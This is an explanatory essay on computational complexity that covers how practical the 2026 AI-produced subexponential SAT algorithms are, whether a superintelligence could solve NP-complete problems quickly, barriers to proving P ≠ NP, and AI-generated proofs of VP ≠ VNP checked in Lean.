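The unstated constant in the exponent determines when the new algorithms start to help. Call it C, and take formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, for which OpenAI's running time is 2^(Cn/√ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is less than 2^n only if √ln n is greater than C, so n must be greater than e^(C²). The condition for general formulas is stricter because of the extra log log n. Ignoring polynomial factors, Dias and Lima's formulas put the crossover with exhaustive search at these sizes:

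| C | Limited clauses per variable | General formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 variables | 10³² variables |
| 3 | 8,100 variables | 10¹²⁶ variables |
| 4 | 9 million variables | 10²⁹⁶ variables |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁴³ variables | 10^3,517 variables |

A crossover near ten million variables would therefore require a constant of about 4, and would apply only to formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. OpenAI's paper does not state a constant, so Dias and Lima worked one out from the proof in its appendix. They found that C is about 600,000 for random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable. The proof then guarantees no improvement on exhaustive search unless n is greater than 2 to the power of 530 billion. A formula that large would not fit in the 10⁹⁰ bits that Lloyd allowed for the observable universe.

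Exhaustive search is also too weak a baseline. The new algorithm would be faster than PPSZ only if C/√ln n is less than 0.386. With C = 4, it would overtake exhaustive search at 9 million variables, but PPSZ only at about 4 × 10⁴⁶. Even with C = 1, it would overtake PPSZ only above about 800 variables, where both would need around 10⁹⁵ steps.

Anthropic's algorithm has a lower crossover, but it is too high to be useful. Majdoddin compared the algorithm with the best existing ones on formulas that have as many clauses as variables. His improvements reduced the crossover from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, he estimates a crossover of 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that better constants cannot bring the crossover down to a useful size. For a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's,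 he derives a minimum crossover of about 2^6,000 variables, using a simplified model that counts only the main term of the running time.

The proofs guarantee these figures, but an algorithm may run faster than its proven bound, as PPSZ may, and somebody could find a simpler algorithm with a much smaller constant. OpenAI cautions that practical improvements will need significant further research, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams told AFP that the result is still theoretical but opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing. Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences. The new algorithms also do not directly break existing encryption.

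### What falls with the hypothesis and what survives

The new algorithms refute SETH as well as ETH, because they solve k-SAT in subexponential time for every fixed k. Williams's original question of whether general satisfiability has an algorithm much faster than 2^n is still open, because general formulas have no limit on clause length and Anthropic's exponent has a factor of k². If clauses have about √log n literals, k² is about log n, which more than cancels the exponent's division by √log n.

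Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, NDTV reports. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic about the field. They propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to the claim that no algorithm solves it in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any positive ε. An exponent of n^0.99 would refute the conjecture, but n/√log n does not, because √log n grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

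Most of the old lower bounds still hold after this change, with a slightly smaller exponent. For networks without crossing links, an algorithm that took 2^(N^0.4) steps would still solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.8) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis also rules out. But the replacement doesn't rule out an exponent such as √N/log N, so bounds that depended on logarithmic factors need other assumptions. Molter derives many of those bounds from FPT ≠ W[1], a standard conjecture that implies, roughly, that searching a network for k points all linked to one another gets steeply harder as k grows.

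The new algorithms also don't speed up every NP-complete problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some problems that would gain subexponential algorithms, including independent set, which asks for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. Problems whose solution must form a connected network are harder to convert into clauses. A natural way of expressing connectedness needs about n log n variables for a network of n points. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent larger than n, so the conversion is no faster than exhaustive search.

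Anyone who cited ETH as a firm limit on algorithm design, however clever the designer, was relying on an unproven conjecture. The proofs that it is false should make people more cautious about treating the Satisfiability Hypothesis or P ≠ NP as settled, but they are little help to anyone hoping for fast solutions to NP-complete problems. Brunner and colleagues measure progress with the power index, the smallest α for which satisfiability takes about 2^(L^α) steps on inputs of length L. Exhaustive search shows that the index is at most 1, and the new algorithms do not lower that bound. Even an index of 0 would not imply P = NP, because an algorithm taking 2^((log L)²) steps would bring the index to 0 and still be superpolynomial.

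The methods behind the new algorithms also seem unlikely to get that far without major changes. Dias and Lima studied a simpler form of OpenAI's main method, which scores each clause directly as in the example above. They proved that, if steps are counted as in OpenAI's paper, it needs at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, on typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. It takes superpolynomial time even on a chain of clauses such as (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬x₄), continued to n variables, though a simple program can count the chain's solutions in linear time. These limits do not cover the sharper methods in OpenAI's paper, and a different algorithm could avoid them.

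## Whether a superintelligence could solve NP-complete problems quickly

Written out in full, Pebblebed's argument that hard problems would limit any artificial mind, however clever, has three premises:

1. Any agent is a physical device, and an ordinary computer can simulate it with at most polynomial overhead.
2. If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.
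3. Whether P ≠ NP is a mathematical fact, which intelligence cannot change.

Suppose P ≠ NP, but a superintelligence could solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in n³ steps. If simulating it at most squared the number of steps, an ordinary computer could solve the same formulas in n⁶ steps. That contradicts P ≠ NP, so no such superintelligence can exist. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm already exists, and a superintelligence could at most discover it.

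The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is hard to dispute. But the claim about simulation is about physics, and P ≠ NP alone does not rule out fast solutions by an agent that has stored different knowledge for each input size. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a superpolynomial running time can still be short for every input size anyone cares about.

### Machines that exploit unusual physics

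The Extended Church–Turing Thesis is the claim that any reasonable digital computer can simulate any other with at most polynomial overhead. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, explains that this is a theorem for specific designs but cannot be proved for every other reasonable design. He adds that P ≠ NP might plausibly limit human brains just as much as electronic computers.

Most computer scientists and physicists expect quantum computers to be an exception to the thesis, possibly the only one that anyone can build. A superintelligence could presumably build a quantum computer, so the argument has to assume a stronger conjecture, that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that this follows from P ≠ NP. However, a quantum search that doesn't exploit the problem's structure only halves the exponent in the running time.

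Other proposals rely on physical processes that seem to solve hard problems. A Steiner tree is the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed, and finding one is NP-hard. Dipping two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water leaves a film that forms a network connecting the pegs. *P=NP* (Bringsjord and Taylor, 2004) argues that the film quickly settles into the shortest network and that, since a computer can simulate soap films efficiently, P = NP.

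Aaronson tried the experiment with three to seven pegs. The soap film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but did so less reliably with more. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network, and sometimes the film failed to connect them all. A film can settle into any arrangement that small changes cannot shorten, just as a rock rolling down a mountain can get stuck in a crevice partway down. The experiment was small, but a process that sometimes fails with so few pegs is unlikely to succeed with thousands.

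Protein folding has the same weakness. Natural proteins fold reliably, probably because evolution weeded out those that didn't. A protein designed to encode a hard formula would not have gone through that selection, so we have no particular reason to expect it to fold quickly.

Time dilation is another apparent shortcut, but it would take exponential energy. A traveller moving at close to the speed of light ages less than people on Earth, so she could leave a computer running at home and return when it had finished. At a billion steps per second, the computer would take 40 trillion years to search all assignments of 100 variables. Even ignoring the weight of the fuel, a one-tonne ship would need about 3.6 × 10³³ joules for her to age only a year in that time, as much energy as the sun gives off in 110 days. Each extra variable doubles the energy. Aaronson points out that the fuel tank would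 also have to be exponentially large, and fuel from its far end would take exponential time to have any effect.

Some proposals assume unlimited speed or precision. A machine that took one second for its first step, half a second for its second, and so on, would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. But within 150 steps, its steps would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and most physicists think that shorter times have no physical meaning. Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine that could do exact arithmetic on numbers of unlimited precision could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, by packing exponentially many digits into a single number. Physicists have strong reasons to think that a region of space can hold at most about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface, which would rule out such numbers for large problems.

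Quantum mechanics is linear, which prevents the part of a quantum state that contains the right answer from influencing all the other parts. Abrams and Lloyd showed that if the equations had a small nonlinear term, a quantum computer that made no errors could amplify an exponentially faint signal and solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Aaronson doubts that the method would work on a real machine, because it could also amplify tiny errors.

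Time travel, if it were possible, would let a computer solve NP-complete problems quickly. A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that returns to its own past. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that the state that comes out of such a loop must match the state that went in, though that state may be a mixture of possibilities with fixed probabilities. In the grandfather paradox, for example, a man is born with probability ½. He goes back and prevents his own birth only if he was born, so the probability that he is born is again ½.

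A very short program can exploit this rule. The assignments of a formula are numbered from 0 to 2^n − 1. The program receives a number x from the loop and checks whether assignment x satisfies the formula. If it does, the program sends x back unchanged; otherwise, it sends back x + 1, or 0 if x was the last number.

Suppose there are four assignments, numbered 0 to 3, and only number 2 is a solution. The program turns 3 into 0, 0 into 1 and 1 into 2, but leaves 2 alone. The loop can consistently contain only 2, so the computer receives the solution without searching for it. If the formula has no solution, the program cycles through all four numbers, and the only consistent mixture gives each the same probability. The computer then receives a random assignment, and the assignment's failure shows that no solution exists. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes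 that this method evaluates the formula just once.

Bacon's *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* uses many loops that each carry a small amount of information. In Aaronson's simplified version, if an ordinary bit is 1 with probability p, interacting with one loop changes this probability to 2p(1 − p), which is almost 2p when p is small. If a formula with n variables has exactly one solution, checking a random assignment gives a bit that is 1 with probability 1/2^n, and about n loops raise this probability to a noticeable level. If the formula has no solution, the bit stays 0. Bacon's scheme can also correct errors, unlike Abrams and Lloyd's.

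Nobody has ever observed a closed timelike curve. Aaronson proposes treating the intractability of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, which would be a reason to doubt any theory that permits such curves. He compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, which also concerns events that would take an extremely long time rather than events that are strictly impossible. He suggests splitting the principle into a mathematical claim, such as P ≠ NP, and the physical claim that no mechanism gives an exponential speedup for searching a black box.

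A superintelligence can't change the mathematical part, but it might discover that the physical part is wrong. Many proposals have failed for different reasons, which is evidence against this but not proof. Quantum physics has already led to one surprise, a fast method for factoring that researchers found only in the 1990s.

### An agent with stored knowledge

P ≠ NP concerns single programs that handle inputs of every size. A superintelligence might instead prepare for each size separately. For example, it could spend centuries studying formulas with 1,000 variables and store whatever helped solve them.

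Complexity theorists call this kind of stored information advice. The advice for size n is a string of bits that is the same for every instance of that size, and its length is at most some fixed power of n. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with such advice. The definition allows any amount of time for preparing the advice.

Equivalently, a problem is in P/poly if it can be solved by circuits, one for each input size, with the number of gates growing only polynomially. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that turns input bits into an answer. A trained neural network is such a circuit, with its weights as the advice, because running it means multiplying and adding numbers of limited precision, which logic gates can do. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights corresponds to a circuit with very roughly 10¹⁵ gates. If the network reasons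 in writing before it answers, it uses the circuit once more for each word, so the total remains polynomial as long as the reasoning has polynomial length. A problem solved by a series of larger and larger networks, one for each input size, is therefore in P/poly if their size and the length of their reasoning grow only polynomially, however long they took to train.

The advice would have to capture some general pattern that makes formulas of a given size easy, because a table of answers would be too large. Ten variables allow 960 different three-literal clauses, and any selection of these is a formula, so a table for just ten variables would need 2⁹⁶⁰ entries.

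Advice can nevertheless solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, no algorithm can determine for every n whether the nth program on a list of all programs ever stops. With advice the problem is trivial, because the advice for size n can be a single bit that gives the answer.

Advice can also replace randomness. Suppose a randomised algorithm gives the wrong answer on each n-bit input with probability less than 1/2^n. A random sequence of coin flips then gives fewer than one wrong answer on average across all 2^n inputs. At least one sequence must therefore give the right answer on every input, and that sequence can be the advice.

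Since advice is so powerful, NP-complete problems could be in P/poly even if P ≠ NP. A theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gives a reason to doubt this. It concerns questions more complicated than those in NP, such as whether a given circuit is the smallest one that computes its function. The answer is "yes" if, for every smaller circuit, there is an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. This condition combines "for every" with "there is", whereas an NP question is only about whether something exists.

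Suppose small circuits could solve NP-complete problems. Finding an input on which our circuit and a smaller rival disagree is an NP search problem, because we can check an input by running both circuits on it. A single small circuit C could therefore find such an input for every smaller rival that doesn't compute the same function as our circuit. The original question then becomes whether there is a circuit C that, for every smaller rival, produces an input on which the rival and our circuit disagree. A faulty C can't cause a wrong "yes", because the question includes a check of each input that C produces.

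The new question has "there is" before "for every", the reverse of the original. Complexity theorists sort such questions into a series of classes, called the polynomial hierarchy, by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". If the order could always be swapped, neighbouring parts of the same type would merge, a question with ten alternating parts would shrink to one with two, and the whole hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Aaronson's 2005 survey calls this almost as implausible as P = NP.

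The theorem therefore makes it unlikely that preparation could make NP-complete problems quick to solve if P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. The theorem and these conjectures only concern how circuit size grows as n increases without limit, so a compact circuit that solved every formula with up to 1,000 variables would not contradict them. A superintelligence might be able to find such a circuit, if one exists.

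### Having a fast algorithm, knowing that it is fast, and proving it

Pebblebed writes that finding an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would solve P versus NP. The existence of such an algorithm would mean that P = NP, but an agent could have and use the algorithm without knowing this, so it might not need a breakthrough in mathematics before it could benefit.

If a superintelligence wrote a SAT solver that always finished within n³ steps on formulas with n variables, users could benefit immediately, because anyone can check the solutions it finds. Tests on millions of formulas might persuade everyone that the solver is always this fast, but they could not prove it. A solver that takes n³ + 2^(n − 10,000) steps would have almost the same running times on formulas with up to 10,000 variables. At 10,040 variables it would take about twice as long as expected, and at 10,100 it would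 take too long to finish in practice.

A proof of the solver's running time matters when the solver finds nothing. If someone has proved that it finds a solution within n³ steps whenever one exists, then finding none in that many steps means that the formula has no solution. Without the proof, the formula might have a solution that takes longer to find.

Proving how good an answer is can take a great deal of computation, even after the answer has been found. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a travelling salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest.

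Mathematicians can also prove that a fast algorithm exists without having the algorithm itself. The best-known examples come from Robertson and Seymour's work on networks. One is for deciding whether a network can be drawn without any links crossing on a sphere with k handles, where one handle gives the surface of a doughnut. For each k, an algorithm can decide this in time proportional to n³, where n is the network's size, by checking for a finite list of forbidden patterns. The list has two patterns for a plain sphere, but nobody knows how to find the complete list for every k.

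Donald Knuth has speculated that somebody will prove P = NP in this way. In his 2017 survey, Aaronson is unsure whether Knuth has a positive reason to believe this or just finds the idea interesting. Either way, Pebblebed's claim that everyone who seriously studies the question believes P ≠ NP is too strong.

### Levin's universal search

If P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions, even without a proof. Levin's second theorem from 1973 implies this. According to *Levin’s Great Discoveries* (2011), Levin gave no hint of how to prove the theorem, and Vladimir Sazonov later worked out a proof. Aaronson's 2017 survey describes a simple version of the algorithm:

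1. List all possible programs, starting with the shortest.
2. In round t, run each of the first t programs on the formula for t steps.
3. Whenever a program produces an assignment, check whether it satisfies the formula.
4. Stop if it does. Otherwise, go on to the next round.

In round 1 the algorithm runs one program for one step, in round 2 it runs two programs for two steps each, and in round 100 it runs a hundred programs for a hundred steps each. Most of the programs are useless. Some loop forever and others output nonsense, but this does no harm because the algorithm limits each program's steps and checks every answer.

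Suppose that program number i on the list finds a solution to every satisfiable formula within p(n) steps. The algorithm gives it enough time by round i or round p(n), whichever is later. The first t rounds take 1² + 2² + … + t² program steps, which is about t³/3. Since i is fixed, p(n) exceeds it for large enough n, and the total is then about p(n)³/3 program steps, plus the time for checking answers. If the program needs n² steps, the algorithm needs about n⁶/3. The algorithm runs in polynomial time whenever some program does, although it contains no information about which program that is.

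Levin's original version avoids cubing the running time, at the cost of its constant factor of about 2^l for a program with l bits.

Both versions are useless in practice because i is so large. If the fast program has 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, up to about 10^2,408 programs of the same length or shorter may come before it. The simple version would not start the fast program until it had started all the earlier ones, and even a formula with three variables could take that long to solve if none of the earlier programs solved it.

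The algorithm never stops on an unsatisfiable formula, because no assignment passes the check. Alternating it with exhaustive search would make it stop eventually, but only after about 2^n steps. If there were a proven time limit for the universal search, the algorithm could give up once it reached that limit.

A superintelligence cannot improve on the growth rate of Levin's original search for finding solutions to satisfiable formulas, whether or not P = NP, but it can reduce the constant factor by working out which programs are worth trying. Human programmers already do this whenever they write a solver without first going through every shorter program. In the example, picking the right program immediately speeds up the search by a factor of about 10^2,408.

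### Four possible worlds

Whether P = NP doesn't settle how useful the best algorithm is. The table gives one possible running time for each of four worlds and the largest formulas that an agent could solve in the worst case, ignoring constant factors:

| World | Best running time | Variables with 10¹⁸ steps | Variables with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = NP, usable algorithm | n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
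| P = NP, huge exponent | n^1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| P ≠ NP, barely above polynomial | n^(log₂ log₂ n) | 38,000 | 136,000 |
| P ≠ NP, steep growth | 1.307^n | 154 | 180 |

If P = NP and a superintelligence found a usable algorithm for NP-complete problems, it could break essentially all the encryption in use on the internet, because a computer can quickly check whether a decryption key is correct. The exceptions are methods that don't depend on computational difficulty, such as the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message. The superintelligence could also search for proofs of famous conjectures, since a computer can check a formal proof step by step. It could look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a large body of data, which might reveal the patterns behind the data.

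Even then, the exponent in the algorithm's running time would matter. Suppose that finding a proof of n symbols takes n² steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second could find a proof of a trillion symbols in about 12 days. If it takes n³ steps, the same search would last about 32 billion years. The algorithm would help only with tasks whose results a program can check quickly. Aaronson pointed out in a 2017 survey that it could produce plays as good as Shakespeare's only if someone could write a program that recognises such plays. Anybody with a copy of the algorithm could use it, so the advantage would not be specific to a superintelligence.

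If P = NP but the fastest polynomial-time algorithm takes n^1,000 steps, it would need about 10^301 steps for a formula with only two variables. An algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps would be faster for formulas with up to about 39,500 variables, at which point both would need around 10^4,600 steps. A superintelligence would therefore use the exponential algorithm, and encryption could remain secure even if P = NP.

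A huge constant factor can make an algorithm as impractical as a huge exponent can. The algorithms announced in October 2026 show that a better growth rate can make little difference in practice.

A large exponent might later be reduced, since Aaronson notes that researchers often improve on a first algorithm that takes n⁶ or n¹⁰ steps. A superintelligence might find such improvements sooner, but it could not lower the exponent if n^1,000 were the best possible.

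Even if P ≠ NP, there could be an algorithm for NP-complete problems that is fast enough for practical use. A running time of n^(log₂ log₂ n), for example, is superpolynomial because its exponent eventually exceeds any fixed number. But the exponent is only 4 for 65,536 variables and 5 for 4.3 billion, and doesn't reach 9 until n is 2⁵¹², more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence with an algorithm this fast could solve every formula with up to 38,000 variables in one second on the machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. It could do much of what a usable proof of P = NP would allow, including breaking any cipher whose key it could express as the solution to a formula of that size.

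Exponential growth isn't necessarily steep either. An algorithm that takes 1.0000001^n steps, Aaronson's example, could handle more than 400 million variables in 10¹⁸ steps. Nobody has proved that 3-SAT has no algorithm this fast, and the evidence for P ≠ NP doesn't settle whether one exists.

If P ≠ NP and running time grows steeply, a superintelligence gains little from more hardware on worst-case instances. It would gain more by improving the algorithm, if a better one existed. Lowering the base from 1.307 to 1.1 would raise the limit for 10¹⁸ steps from 154 variables to 434, and lowering it to 1.01 would raise the limit to 4,165. The superintelligence could still solve the many larger formulas that are not worst cases.

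In his 2005 survey, Aaronson states his principle without referring to growth rates. He assumes that no physical procedure can take any network of 100 million points and decide within 10⁸⁰ seconds, with at least a two-thirds chance of being right, whether 10 million of the points are all linked to one another. If the running times in the table applied to this problem, with n as the number of points, an n³ algorithm would take 10²⁴ steps and an n^(log₂ log₂ n) algorithm about 10³⁸. A superintelligence with either algorithm could prove him wrong, so his principle could fail whether or not P = NP. An n^1,000 algorithm would take 10^8,000 steps, and the number of steps for a 1.307^n algorithm would have more than 11 million digits.

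## Why P versus NP is hard to settle and how far AI systems have come

The argument that no superintelligence could solve NP-complete problems quickly depends on P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the question was still open on 3 December 2026, though AI systems had by then produced claimed proofs of several famous, closely related conjectures.

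### Why most researchers believe P ≠ NP

The main evidence that P ≠ NP is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Tens of thousands of problems are now known to be equivalent to 3-SAT, and people in logistics, chip design and biology have worked on their own versions for more than fifty years. These failures are less independent than they look, because since the 1970s a proof that a problem is NP-complete has usually been a reason to stop looking for a fast algorithm.

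William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers three times. In 2002, 61 per cent said that P ≠ NP, compared with 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Most of the rise came from people who had previously given no opinion. Among those who took a side, close to nine in ten said P ≠ NP each time. Respondents chose to take part, and all three polls predate the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) announced in October 2026.

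Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation led him to lower his probability that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 per cent after a result in November. Lance Fortnow, who writes Computational Complexity with Gasarch, says that his own belief in P ≠ NP has not wavered.

Ryan Williams was already more doubtful before October. In an essay from the late 2010s, he gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80 per cent and ETH 70 per cent. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, this left 20 per cent for P = NP and 10 per cent for P ≠ NP with ETH false. Someone who held those views and then learned only that ETH was false would give P ≠ NP a one in three chance. That figure is derived from old guesses and is not Williams's present opinion, but it shows how much the effect of the refutation depends on prior beliefs.

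Donald Knuth expects a proof that P = NP, but one that reveals no usable algorithm. Suppose M is a fixed number too large to write out. So many algorithms take n^M steps on an input of size n that he finds it hard to believe they all fail to solve an NP-complete problem.

### Ruling out every algorithm

For some problems, however, mathematicians can prove that every candidate fails, no matter how many there are. Consider a program D that takes the text of any yes-or-no program, runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps, where n is the text's length, and gives the opposite answer. If a program takes n^M steps, we can pad its text with useless symbols until 2^n is larger than n^M, however large M is. D then finishes running the program and gives the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can therefore match D on every input. This method of building something that disagrees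 with every candidate is called diagonalization.

The proof doesn't depend on how any of the programs work. But D takes exponential time, and nobody knows how to build a similar problem in NP.

Without such a trick, a proof has to deal with algorithms that look nothing like a search. In his June 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an absurd example that Gasarch invented for deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. It calculates the eigenvalues of the network's table of links, which are numbers that describe the table as a whole. It answers "yes" if the eigenvalues in some positions p and q on the list differ by more than 1/k and p and q are both prime. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP must rule it out, along with infinitely many stranger ones.

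Several readers objected that having infinitely many algorithms to rule out doesn't by itself make a proof hard. The proof that no program can decide for every program whether it halts also rules out infinitely many candidates, and it is short. Fortnow's better evidence is that researchers have proved very little about satisfiability. They can't even show that no algorithm solves it in n² steps.

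### Three barriers to a proof

In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that diagonalization of this simple kind cannot settle P versus NP. They imagined giving every program the same black box, which answers certain questions in one step. The proof about D still works, because D can use the box whenever the program it is running does. A proof relativizes if it still works no matter which box is added. Baker, Gill and Solovay found one box that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no proof that relativizes can settle the question.

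The box that makes P and NP equal answers any question that a program could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. Exhaustive search takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, because it can erase each assignment before trying the next. One question to the box can therefore replace the whole search.

The box that makes them different hides at most one string of each length and returns "yes" only for a hidden string. The problem is to decide whether it hides a string of length n. The string itself is a certificate, so the problem is in NP. Suppose a program queries the box n³ times. With n = 10, it checks at most 1,000 of the 1,024 possible strings. We have the box return "no" every time. If the program outputs that there is no hidden string, we hide one of the 24 or more strings it didn't check. If it outputs that there is one, we hide nothing. The program is wrong in both cases.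 Repeating this for every polynomial-time program, each at a different length, produces a box for which none of them solves the problem.

Many researchers turned instead to circuits, hoping to prove that NP-complete problems need circuits of more than polynomial size, which would imply P ≠ NP. The most natural strategy is to find a property that makes a function too irregular for any small circuit to compute, and then to prove that some NP problem has it. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that this strategy conflicts with cryptography.

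A function that takes 20 bits and returns one bit has a table of about a million answers. A random function's table looks like a million coin flips. A good cipher with a 200-bit key can produce a table that looks just as random to anyone without the key, even though a small circuit computes each entry. Suppose half of all random tables have the irregularity property, no small circuit's table has it, and a program can check for it reasonably quickly. That program can then tell the cipher's table from coin flips, so the proof would contain a method of attacking ciphers. Razborov and Rudich called such arguments natural proofs and showed that they must fail if strong enough ciphers exist.

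The remaining barrier concerns a technique from around 1990 that does not relativize. It replaces logic with arithmetic, so that "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. This equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't, but we can also calculate it for other values of x and y. At x = y = ½ it equals ¾, the fraction of the four assignments that satisfy the clause, so a single calculation gives information about all four.

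Aaronson and Avi Wigderson asked in 2008 whether this extra power would be enough. They considered a program that can query the box and also evaluate a polynomial that matches the box's answers at 0 and 1. Suppose the strings have one bit and the box hides the string 1. The polynomial could be x, which equals ½ at x = ½ and so reveals that something is hidden. But 2x² − x also matches the box at 0 and 1, and it equals 0 at ½, the same value an empty box would give. For strings of n bits, if a program makes fewer than 2^n queries, there is always a polynomial that is 0 at every point the program checked and 1 at a hidden string. Aaronson and Wigderson called this barrier algebrization and showed that the known results obtained with the arithmetic technique do not get past it.

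All three barriers rule out methods of proof, but a proof may still exist. In 2010, Williams got past all three by using an algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search to prove a lower bound for a restricted kind of circuit. His result was still far from a proof that P ≠ NP.

### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The statement concerns arithmetic circuits, which start from variables and constants and can only add, multiply and reuse earlier results. For example, a circuit can compute (x + y)⁸ in four operations by adding once and squaring three times.

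The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers, or matrix, into a single number. For a matrix with a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger matrices, each term is the product of one entry from every row, with no two from the same column. The determinant subtracts half of the terms, while the permanent adds them all. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms.

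The shortcut for computing determinants fails for permanents. Subtracting one row of a matrix from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so we can use such subtractions to fill most of the matrix with zeros. But they can change the permanent. If all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1, its determinant is 0 and its permanent is 2. Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives a bottom row of zeros, which leaves the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent to 0.

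If the rows of a matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 means that a worker can do a job, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that calculating the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and arithmetic circuit size all grow only polynomially. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains the polynomials that are sums, possibly with exponentially many terms, of values of a polynomial in VP. The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant showed that, in nearly all number systems, VP = VNP only if the permanent is also in VP.

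Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of (log n)^(5/4). Both bounds grow faster than every power of n, but only slightly. If the constant in Anthropic's bound were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would overtake n³ only for matrices with more than 134 million rows. For 1,024 rows, the bound would be about three million operations, while the best known methods take roughly 2^1,024.

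The number systems that the proofs cover depend on the polynomial. Aaronson says that the lower bounds hold over every field (a number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) except those of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 equals 0. In those fields, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The title of Anthropic's paper, which Faisal (2026) gives as "VP ≠ VNP over every field" in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, is consistent with this because the paper also covers a different polynomial. That polynomial adds up the products of link weights along every closed route that visits each point of a network once, and kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that its bound holds over all fields.

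### What Lean and people have checked

Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Anthropic's AI model Claude as its only author, though Faisal reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The formal version of the paper has about 73,000 lines of code for the Lean proof checker. OpenAI also published a Lean version of its proof.

Lean uses a small program called a kernel to check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages because any one bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

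As with the ETH proofs, people still have to confirm that the formal definitions are the right ones. Anthropic released the proof with documentation stating that no human mathematician had checked it, NDTV reports. In late November, Root.cz said that there was still no public evidence of a full independent review by mathematicians. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October.

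Three of those papers have been withdrawn because of a sign error, but none of them had a Lean version. The VP ≠ VNP result is probably correct. Aaronson considers its Lean proofs more certain than a typical journal article, and assumes that proofs released by either company are correct unless he learns otherwise. Having proofs from two competing companies also makes a mistake less likely, although Aaronson's first impression was that they use similar techniques.

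### Why VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP

An arithmetic circuit has to compute the right polynomial for all possible numbers, using only addition and multiplication. An ordinary program that counts job assignments needs the right answer only for tables of zeros and ones, and it can also operate on individual bits, compare numbers and branch on the results. The new proofs don't rule out a fast program that counts this way.

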